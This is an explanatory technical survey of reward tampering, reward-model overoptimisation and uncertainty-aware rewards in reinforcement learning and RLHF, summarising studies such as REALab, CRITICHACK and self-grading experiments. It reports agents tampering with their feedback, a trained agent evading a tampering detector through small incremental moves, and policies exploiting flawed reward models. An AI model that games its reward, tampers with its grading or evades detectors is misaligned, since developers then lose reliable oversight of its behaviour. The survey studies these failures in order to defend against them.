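Action probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and a bonus shared by all actions has no effect on average. In ordinary training, the action that receives feedback is the action taken, so the offset depends on the action being judged and the term can't be separated into factors.

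Suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. It currently does each half the time.

| Action taken | Score if the query is "work" | Score if the query is "press" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Working correctly comes out 1 point ahead of pressing the button, and this lead would be the same however often the agent pressed it. An ordinary agent receives a score only for the action it takes, 1 for working or 10 for pressing, so it learns to press.

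The offsets cancel only on average. In a step where the agent presses the button and the query is also "press", the score of 10 makes pressing more likely. Large offsets therefore make training noisier even when they don't bias it.

Q-learning has a further complication. While the policy favours pressing, the agent often presses and often draws "press" as the query, so most updates to the estimated value of pressing happen when the score is inflated. Uesato and colleagues correct this by making larger updates for queries that the policy rarely draws. They ran an example with the same approvals and offset 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected algorithm favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected one did so in 15 runs, and an algorithm that used approval of the action taken did so in none.

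### Scores that the agent can push around

Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so an agent can change its feedback by moving a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then stands on a sensor that opens a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

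The supervisor was a neural network already trained on the true rewards. It made no attempt to mark tampering down.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
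| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reached the same level.

Most of the improvement came from training on approval. An ordinary agent has a reason to look for the blocks, because moving one may bring more reward later. Agents trained on approval of the action they took tampered only if they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning. In a second task, where the supervisor did mark tampering down, agents tampered in only 1% of episodes even without decoupling, so that task doesn't test whether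 decoupling helps. The results are averages of only two training runs per method.

The tampering penalty failed because it made the tampering detector part of the reward, so the agent could learn to game the detector too. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, and it detected every case in tests on an ordinary agent that was not used in its training. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the network's output, and ended the episode if the network's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The agent learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off. The researchers suggest that developers could instead keep a detector out of training and use it to decide whether to deploy the finished system.

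### Corruption that favours one answer

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption of an equal offset is too strong for many real settings, and suspect that it doesn't hold in REALab either. They worry about exceptions where an action raises the scores of queries about that same action.

Suppose the button adds 10 only when the supervisor is judging "press". If the agent presses with probability $p$, the average score for "press" is $10p$, and the score for "work" stays at 1. Training therefore favours pressing if the agent already presses more than one time in ten. Below that rate, the agent learns to press less and less. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method may still work if such actions are rare at the start. It would be much less safe for an agent that has already learned to manipulate.

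A persuasive message to a grader could easily be an action of this kind. If a model convinces the grader that its plan is excellent, the grader will probably rate that plan higher without rating every alternative higher too, so the offset doesn't cancel.

The method also needs a supervisor who can foresee consequences. The simulated supervisor could do this because it had learned the long-run value of each action from the true rewards. A person would have to imagine what would have followed from an action the agent did not take, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging one it did take. Their agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise. (MONA, a later method, also relies on far-sighted approval, and researchers have tried it with language models.)

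### Estimating trust from the learning process

Instead of changing how it collects feedback, a learner can try to estimate how far to trust the feedback it has. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, propose doing so without any outside evidence. Their monitor-trust-regulator framework has three parts:

- The **monitor** records how the policy has behaved over the last 50 updates, including how far it has moved and how much its uncertainty about actions has fluctuated.
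- The **trust estimator** sorts these records into two clusters, one of which represents stable learning. The trust weight $w$ is the estimated probability that an experience belongs to the stable cluster.
- The **regulator** multiplies each update by $w$, so an experience with a trust of 0.2 has a fifth of its normal effect.

One experiment tested the trust weights with PPO on a simulated running robot, replacing 30% of the rewards with random values during training. The average return rose from 805 with plain PPO to 854 with the trust weights. The standard deviation was more than 100 in both cases, and each method was run only five times, so chance could easily explain the difference. The worst result improved more clearly, from 383 to 634.

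Zhang and colleagues then made the corruption depend on the state. They replaced rewards only when the robot was in a certain region, again with a probability of 30%. The average return was 1,914 (standard deviation 158) with the trust weights and 1,054 (standard deviation 182) without. This is a much larger effect, but they compared the weights only with plain PPO. Because the weights can only make updates smaller, an obvious further comparison would be PPO with smaller updates throughout.

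The corrupted rewards in this test were still random, so unlike the house robot's shower sensor, they did not consistently make the region look better than it was. In another test, Zhang and colleagues reversed all the rewards for the first 30% of training, and trust fell and later recovered. But they report only the trust level for that test, so it is unclear whether the robot ran any better.

A consistent error may produce stable learning. A robot that gets the maximum reward every time it showers will settle on showering, and its policy will then change little and its uncertainty will be low. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier and, early in training, labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The classifier's uncertainty fell rapidly while the labels were wrong and stayed low after the correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that signals from inside the learner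 may be useless against an adversary that adapts to the method.

### Discounting rewards when estimates disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as the measure of reliability. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators score the rewards. With the settings in the experiments, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

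$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

where μ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' scores. An action with an estimated value of 10 and no disagreement scores 10. One with an estimated value of 12 scores only 4.8 if the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.

When an action's value is negative, the formula gives it a higher score if the estimates disagree. An action worth −4 scores −4 if all the estimates agree but −2 if the standard deviations add up to 1. Singha proves that the score falls with uncertainty only for positive values.

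The main test used a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 10, three traps that showed a reward of 4, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times. The claimed 93.6% fall in reward-hacking incidents comes from this difference. Three other methods, which restrict the policy or use cautious value estimates, did no better than the standard agent.

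The simulated annotators make this test much easier than it looks. One of them gives scores with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so disagreement marks the places the agent should avoid. The competing methods did not use this signal. Singha also tried the method without the annotators on a smaller grid, and trap visits still fell from about 16 to 4, so disagreement among the agent's own estimates also seems to help. With the annotators, trap visits fell to about zero.

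It is also doubtful that the agent learned the task. On the large grid it averaged 1.23 points per episode, but walking directly to the goal would score more than 8. An agent can avoid every trap by wandering through empty cells. On the smaller grid, Singha reports an average true return of −4.0, which is exactly the total penalty for taking all 40 steps without reaching the goal. The observed return there was 9.1, which would fit a direct walk to the goal, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

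Singha also tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots. On the walking task, the method kept the return near 110, while other agents reached about 350. Singha treats the higher returns as exploitation because a reference policy with a penalty for jerky movement reached only about 108, but a high return alone doesn't establish that an agent was gaming the reward.

The method assumes, as Singha states, that the reward can be badly wrong only where uncertainty is high. That assumption would fail for the annotators in the earlier example, who all preferred invented references. They agree with one another, so the agent would have no reason to discount their scores.

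### Predicting which errors training will amplify

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) test a reward model before training starts, on the mistakes the policy already makes. They studied Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's work from camera images and a written instruction. In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one.

Their prediction comes from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, described earlier. For an outcome category $c$ with probability $p(c)$, and for weak optimisation (a large penalty weight τ), that solution gives

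$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\tau)} = \mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}[\hat r]$$

A category of attempts becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all the policy's attempts, even if successful attempts score higher. In the drawer task, the overall average was 0.32 before training.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score before training | Share after training |
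|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 27% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | about 0.18 | 48% |

Training turned many of the low-scoring failures into successes, and about as many into wrong-drawer failures. When Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, the success rate rose to 31%, while wrong-drawer failures rose only to about 16%.

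Two common checks would have missed the problem. The success rate rose during training, and the reward model seemed accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that made little progress. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was about 54%, barely above chance.

To run the check, developers collect 120 to 512 attempts from the untrained policy, label the outcomes and compare their average scores. A single training run takes 5,040 attempts. Developers also have to decide which attempts an error could replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but chose between two cubes by their position. A wrong stack could therefore replace a correct one, so Luo and colleagues compared the scores of those two outcomes rather than using the overall average.

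Luo and colleagues tried three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training would amplify the error in only one. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. All nine predictions across both tasks were correct, and the researchers had made seven of them before training.

The drawer result also held on a physical robot. In 120 trials per method, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the initial policy and 10% for policies trained on task completion.

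Following the same reasoning, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place after each simulated attempt, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. Before training, the average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, because the new images showed that drawer in its starting position. The repair almost eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures, and their rate on the physical robot was 11%. In the stacking arrangement where errors had risen to 69%, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The repair needs no labels but requires a simulator that can move objects back.

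The formula describes weak optimisation. With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In some smaller experiments, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell.

A developer could run a similar check on a language model by labelling a few hundred of its answers before training. If the reward model scores answers with invented references above the average for all answers, training is likely to make them more common, even if well-sourced answers score higher still. Luo and colleagues note that other researchers have derived the same condition for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The check covers only errors that someone has thought to label and that the model already makes before training, so it can't predict gaming that first appears during training.

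## Language-model experiments that discount uncertain reward scores

Some methods try to protect training from errors that nobody has identified in advance, unlike the check by Luo and colleagues. They estimate the uncertainty of each reward-model score, then lower the uncertain scores or give them less weight. This helps only if the wrong scores that a policy exploits also have high estimated uncertainty.

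### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher score still means a better output. To measure it, researchers score the same responses with both the proxy, which the policy trains on, and a held-out standard, such as an answer key or a stronger reward model that stands in for human graders. They then plot both scores against the number of training steps or the KL divergence from the starting model.

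Later experiments followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a stronger "gold" reward model to judge a policy trained against a proxy reward model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two studies from 2023 tried to delay overoptimisation by scoring the same responses with a group of reward models, called an ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) summarise both in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules, which are more cautious, reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Helping or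 Herding?*, also found that ensembles help, but noted that the members can share the same failures.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, give a recent example of a proxy score diverging from a held-out score. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy score was a weighted sum of citations (1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3), each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. It did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The held-out score was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response with no readable answer.

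During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero because the model gave far fewer right answers but also far fewer wrong ones. On 320 test questions, the untrained model answered 90%, getting 50% right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. The trained model answered only 10.9%, getting 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.04.

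The missing answers may be due to the length limit rather than a learned tendency to avoid answering. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than fits in 256 tokens, so many responses were probably cut off before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not separate the two explanations, and they trained only one model. Their proxy was also unrelated to correctness from the start, whereas a learned reward model usually tracks it to some degree. The run therefore provides little evidence about how quickly a learned reward model fails.

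### Correlation as a detector

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between proxy and true reward over a rolling window of 128 scores. A value near 1 means the higher-scoring responses are the better ones. In this run, the correlation stayed near zero, often dipped below it, and ended at −0.020.

Developers would have to label some responses for true reward to use this detector. That can be worthwhile when they can afford to label a sample but not enough responses to train on. The sample can't be very small, because with 128 labels and no real relationship, chance alone will often produce correlations between −0.17 and 0.17.

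Correlation also measures only whether the proxy ranks the responses in the right order, so it would not change if every response became worse by the same amount. When nearly every response has a true reward of 0, as at the end of the legal run, the true reward varies too little for the correlation to be informative. A developer would also need to track the share of correct answers.

A second measure, the regret gap, is the gain in proxy reward minus the rescaled gain in true reward. It assumes that the two rewards rise together during the first tenth of training. That assumption failed in the legal run, where accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The KL divergence from the starting model was only about 0.007 at step 45, so it would have been of little use as an early warning either.

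Sahoo and Shenk designed a third detector to score how lawyerly a response looks. Its score depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so training raised the score to its maximum and it could no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that includes the three ensemble rules as special cases. They replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution $p(r)$ over the rewards it might deserve. They then imagine an adversary who can swap $p$ for a less favourable distribution $Q$, but who pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

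$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

Here β is the KL coefficient, which the earlier training objective called τ.

The minimum follows from a distribution that shifts probability towards low rewards:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta[\log p(r) - \log Q^*(r) - \log Z]$. Putting this into the adversary's total gives

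$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing $Q^*$, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose one response certainly deserves a reward of 2, while another has an even chance of deserving 7 or −1. The second has the higher average, 3. At β = 1, its effective reward is

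$$-\log\left(\frac{e^{-7}+e^{1}}{2}\right) \approx -0.31$$

The certain response keeps its reward of 2 and scores higher. The uncertain response scores close to its worst case of −1 because the adversary can make that outcome almost certain for a penalty of only about 0.69.

The value of β determines how much the gamble is worth:

| β | Effective reward of the gamble | Average minus variance penalty |
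|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| 1 | −0.31 | −5.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | −77.00 |

When β is large, changing the distribution costs the adversary too much, so the effective reward approaches the average. When β is small, changes are almost free and it approaches the worst possible reward. Between these extremes, a series expansion starts with

$$\tilde r \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

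where μ is the average reward and σ² its variance. This is the third ensemble rule, and it is exact if the distribution is normal. In the gamble, it works well at β = 10 but gives −5 at β = 1, although no possible reward is below −1.

Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate with only 3 to 10 members. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

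### How much caution the formula implies

Uncertainty can also raise the effective reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a second version from Bayesian reasoning, without an adversary, in which both minus signs become plus signs. The same gamble is then worth about 6.31 at β = 1. The argument for the pessimistic version is that training pushes a policy toward high scores, so the policy behaves somewhat like an adversary looking for the reward model's mistakes.

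The formula also needs a value for β, for which Hahami and colleagues use the KL coefficient "for simplicity". They present the resulting variance penalty as a principled default, but it can be extremely cautious at the coefficients developers use. The legal run had a KL coefficient of 0.02, which would make the penalty 25 times the variance. A response with a 99% chance of deserving a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of deserving 0 would then have an effective reward of only about 0.09. If the coefficient is close to zero, as in much recent training for mathematics, only the worst case counts. Developers would therefore need to set the degree of caution separately, which Hahami and colleagues allow. They have not tested any of these choices in training.

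Taking the lowest score in an ensemble can also fail because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so one reward model may score everything about five points lower than another. The lowest score then always comes from the lower-scoring model, and the ensemble is no more cautious than that model alone. Developers can avoid this by giving the reward models a common zero, for example by shifting each model's scores so that the starting model's responses average zero.

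### Estimating uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Some methods train several small scoring networks on top of one language model and use the spread of their scores. Others calculate how far a single scoring network's parameters could vary and still fit the limited data. Each method gives every response a range of plausible rewards.

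The comparison treats a preference as confident if the score ranges for the two responses do not overlap. For example, if a reward model gives response A a range of 2 to 4 and response B a range of 0.5 to 1.5, its preference for A is confident. If the graders chose B, that preference counts as a confident error. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have done better with other design choices, particularly by starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards.

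Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts the width of intervals until they cover a chosen share of known cases. Their method, UARM, has three steps:

1. The reward model predicts a series of cut-off values that divide the plausible rewards for a response into equally likely bands.
2. On responses with known ratings, the program finds how many neighbouring bands an interval needs to include the true rating 90% of the time.
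3. For a new response, it uses the narrowest interval made of that many bands. A wide interval means that the score is uncertain.

The 90% guarantee is an average, and it assumes that new responses resemble those with known ratings. The intervals could meet it by covering every ordinary response and missing every response in an unusual 10%. Pan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for individual responses, but it holds only as the calibration data grows without limit and the predicted cut-offs become accurate. They acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if training greatly changes the policy's responses.

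### Giving uncertain scores less weight

Pan and colleagues designed the intervals for GRPO, the training algorithm in the legal run. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

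One extreme score can distort the advantages of a whole group of responses. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief tip. A good, short answer scores 8, while a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20. The four responses average 9, so the padded answer gets an advantage of 1.66, while the good answer gets −0.15 and training discourages it.

UARM multiplies each advantage by a weight that falls as the interval widens:

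$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average score, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise variance of response $i$'s score, calculated from the width of its interval. $\sigma_s^2$ is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. If the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1, its advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40.

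The good answer's advantage falls from −0.15 to about −0.22 because the average still includes the inflated score. The weight is always positive, so it can shrink an advantage but can't change its sign. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the average as well would address this, and so would a pessimistic reward that lowered the padded answer's score before GRPO computed the average.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces the gaming of reward models, but the experiments they report test only its predictions on fixed datasets. They selected the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in ratings the scores explained.

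| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 96% | 99% |

The intervals clearly identify responses that the reward model scores well, but they do so only slightly better than the best competing method. Fuller tests in reinforcement learning have yet to be done.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to remove small differences between scores. The researchers used a popular reward model to score several answers to a question asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. "Novak Djokovic" scored −1.3 and "Robert Farah" scored −19.3, although both are correct. A policy can learn to exploit such differences without becoming more accurate.

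Their method scores each response repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. It uses the spread of the results to group similar scores into levels, and gives every response in a level the same reward. They report that, on tests of mathematics and instruction following, training on these levels never did significantly worse than training on the raw scores and often did much better. However, grouping can't correct scores that are in the wrong order. For example, the same reward model scored a wrong answer, Jack Sock, at −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

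### Pessimism when choosing among many answers

Overoptimisation can also happen without training the language model. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N provides more good answers to choose from, but also more bad answers that the reward model overrates.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are accurate for similar answers and poor for unusual ones, so they use the prediction error as the penalty:

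$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

$T$ is the reward model's features, $P$ is the small network's prediction of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy when choosing from 512 answers.

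| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% at a smaller N and then declined. The penalty prevented most of that decline. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so picking the most typical answer was better than also considering the reward score. Those results show that the reward model was a poor guide on unfamiliar problems, but not that the penalty separated the model's good scores from its bad ones.

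When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own features, the best final accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9% rather than 81.0%.

Best-of-N selection is an easier test than training because it can make an answer at most N times as likely as before. It also leaves the language model unchanged, whereas a policy trained against the penalty could learn to write bad answers that resemble typical ones.

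### A judge with calibrated probabilities

When answers are either right or wrong, a judge that gives accurate probabilities doesn't need a separate penalty for uncertainty. If it gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct, the reward is 0.6, which is also the average true reward for such answers.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge of this kind from a language model with 27 billion parameters. It reads a solution to a mathematics problem, without the reference answer, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options, "correct" and "incorrect", because the order can affect the probability. They then adjusted the averages with a two-parameter formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

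They compared it with a judge that used the same underlying model, prompt and adjustments, but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-token predictions. They used each judge to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. Further runs used random rewards or the answer key.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge using next-token probabilities | 75.5% |
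| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Calibration was measured by grouping answers by the judge's probability and comparing that probability with the share of answers that were correct. Over 25,600 answers written during training, the average gap was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the other. This is a stronger test than usual because the answers came from the changing policy, which neither judge had seen during calibration. Since both judges had the same two-parameter adjustment, the improvement came from the trained component that produces the probabilities.

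Better calibration did not clearly lead to a better policy. The difference of 1.3 percentage points between the two judges could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest this is partly because in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so neither judge's scores could help much there.

The experiment also doesn't establish that calibration prevents gaming. Both judges gave average rewards below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 steps, so the less calibrated judge showed no sign of being gamed either. Each reward was tested in only one training run, and the researchers work for the company that built the calibrated judge.

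### When reward models are confidently wrong together

Disagreement within an ensemble shows where limited data allows different conclusions, but it does not reveal an error that every member learns from the data. For example, four reward models trained on the judgments of the graders in the earlier example, most of whom preferred invented references, could all learn to score such references highly and show little disagreement about them.

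| Answer | Scores from the four models | Average | Effective reward at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an invented reference | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sound but unusual | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The sound answer has the higher average score, but the answer with the invented reference has the higher pessimistic reward because its scores vary less across the models. Low uncertainty therefore means that the scores are consistent, but they can still be wrong.

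Most ways of saving computation make this worse. Small scoring networks that share one language model also share its blind spots. If that model represents a real and an invented reference in the same way, none of the networks can tell them apart. The penalty for unfamiliar answers also misses invented references if the language model already writes them often, because they count as typical.

Tests on held-out comparisons can also miss the problem. If the same graders labelled the test pairs, the reward model's confident preference for the invented reference matches the label, and the measures in *RewardUQ* would count it as a confident success.

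The calibrated judge can make confident errors when the task changes. On code, only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 before adjustment were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that a model reading code without running it can't detect a rare case that makes a hidden test fail. In a separate training run on difficult mathematics problems, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved from 72.2% to 74.1% on MATH500. Training with the answer key led to 75.3%, but with only one run of each, the gap could be due to chance.

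Ensembles can still help with errors that differ between their members, such as those caused by random starting values. Dealing with errors that come from the graders, the training data or the shared language model requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

### Fresh labels during training

One remedy is to label some of the answers the policy is currently writing. Agnihotri and Kapoor found in an offline test that 100 labelled answers from the same domain reduced the judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. They propose the same remedy for difficult mathematics problems.

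The labels have to include answers that the judge is confident about, because labelling only the uncertain ones, as many methods do to save money, misses confident errors. If 74 of 100 randomly chosen high-scoring answers are correct, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a judge that gives them a 90% chance of being correct is overconfident. Rare errors need more labels, since a trick that appears in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100.

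Recalibration also has a limited effect on training, because the two-parameter adjustment raises or lowers the probabilities without changing their order. If the judge scores faulty code above correct code, it still does so afterwards, and GRPO still reinforces the faulty code. To change the order, developers have to retrain the judge, give it new evidence such as the results of running the code, or use the labels directly in training, as Moya and colleagues did with their audits.

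*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward system itself during training. The program trains models for creative writing and roleplay, where no answer key exists. The reward system starts as a language model that scores answers against a list of criteria. Every five training steps, another model examines recent answers and their scores, looks for a weakness in the scoring, and proposes several revisions. The program then scores the same answers with the old and revised systems, and keeps a revision only if it corrects the weakness and still gives good answers high scores.

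A revision can change both the criteria and how the system calculates scores from them. For example, if the policy begins to include unsupported statistics, adding a criterion for evidence may hardly affect the score of an answer that does well on everything else. A separate deduction for unsupported claims has a larger effect. Revisions can also help when most answers score close to the maximum, because the policy then has few differences in score to learn from.

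Li and colleagues report gains of 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay over the starting model, and less gaming of the reward. Language models also judged the final evaluation. Using several judges protects against the quirks of any single judge, but not against a preference they share with the model that revises the rewards. Fresh answers help reveal new ways to game the reward, but someone or something still has to recognise them.

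### Harmless errors and the cost of caution

Not every error needs correcting. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of a wrong score depends on how likely the policy is to write that response. In a simplified model, they find two kinds of error that usually do little harm:

- The response has a wrong score, but the score is below the policy's average at the start of training, so training does not make the response more common. (This does some harm if the response is one of the best.)
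- The policy hardly ever writes the response at the start, so its score has little influence.

The second kind is safe only for a limited time. In the proof, the threshold for a small enough initial probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a rare response that the reward model greatly overrates can still cause problems during long training.

Some reward-model errors even speed up learning. In the simplest version of the model, training changes a response's probability at a rate equal to its current probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the policy's average score. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer worth 1 with a probability of 1%, a mediocre one worth 0.5 with a probability of 50%, and a bad one worth 0 the rest of the time. The average score is 0.26, so the excellent answer's probability rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 and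 the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, about 16 times as fast. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer is above average and becomes more likely.

Shang and colleagues prove that a policy drawn toward mediocre answers can take arbitrarily long to progress. They also show that giving partial credit can slow learning if the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. When they adjusted the standard accuracy measure for reward models to count harmful errors more heavily, it usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

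By the same reasoning, a penalty for uncertainty can also suppress good answers. Lowering the score of a common, mediocre answer may help, but an excellent answer that the policy rarely writes is also likely to be unfamiliar to the reward model. A large penalty can push that answer's score below the average, and training then makes it even rarer. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that keep the choice of answers close to what the original model usually writes, because these methods also rule out better, unusual answers.

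In their own experiment, moving from four-fifths of the weight on the penalty to all of it lowered accuracy on GSM8K only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.8%. The drop could be much larger for a policy that can decline to answer. In the earlier example, the gamble between 7 and −1 averaged 3 but had an effective reward of −0.31 at β = 1. If "I don't know" reliably scores 0, a pessimistic reward would teach the policy to say that instead of taking the gamble.

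## Language-model experiments in which the model can affect its own grade

In the experiments on uncertain scores, the model could change only what it wrote, and a separate system scored the result. Some training setups also let the model influence the scoring. In the simplest case, it writes its own score. In others, it may write the tests that check its code, or the answers that graders compare to build a reward model.

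### When the model's own grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied this case with support from the UK AI Security Institute. ("Wireheading" is an older name for tampering with one's own reward signal, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.) They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

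- In the control condition, the reward was an external score, and the model gave no grade.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was the reward.

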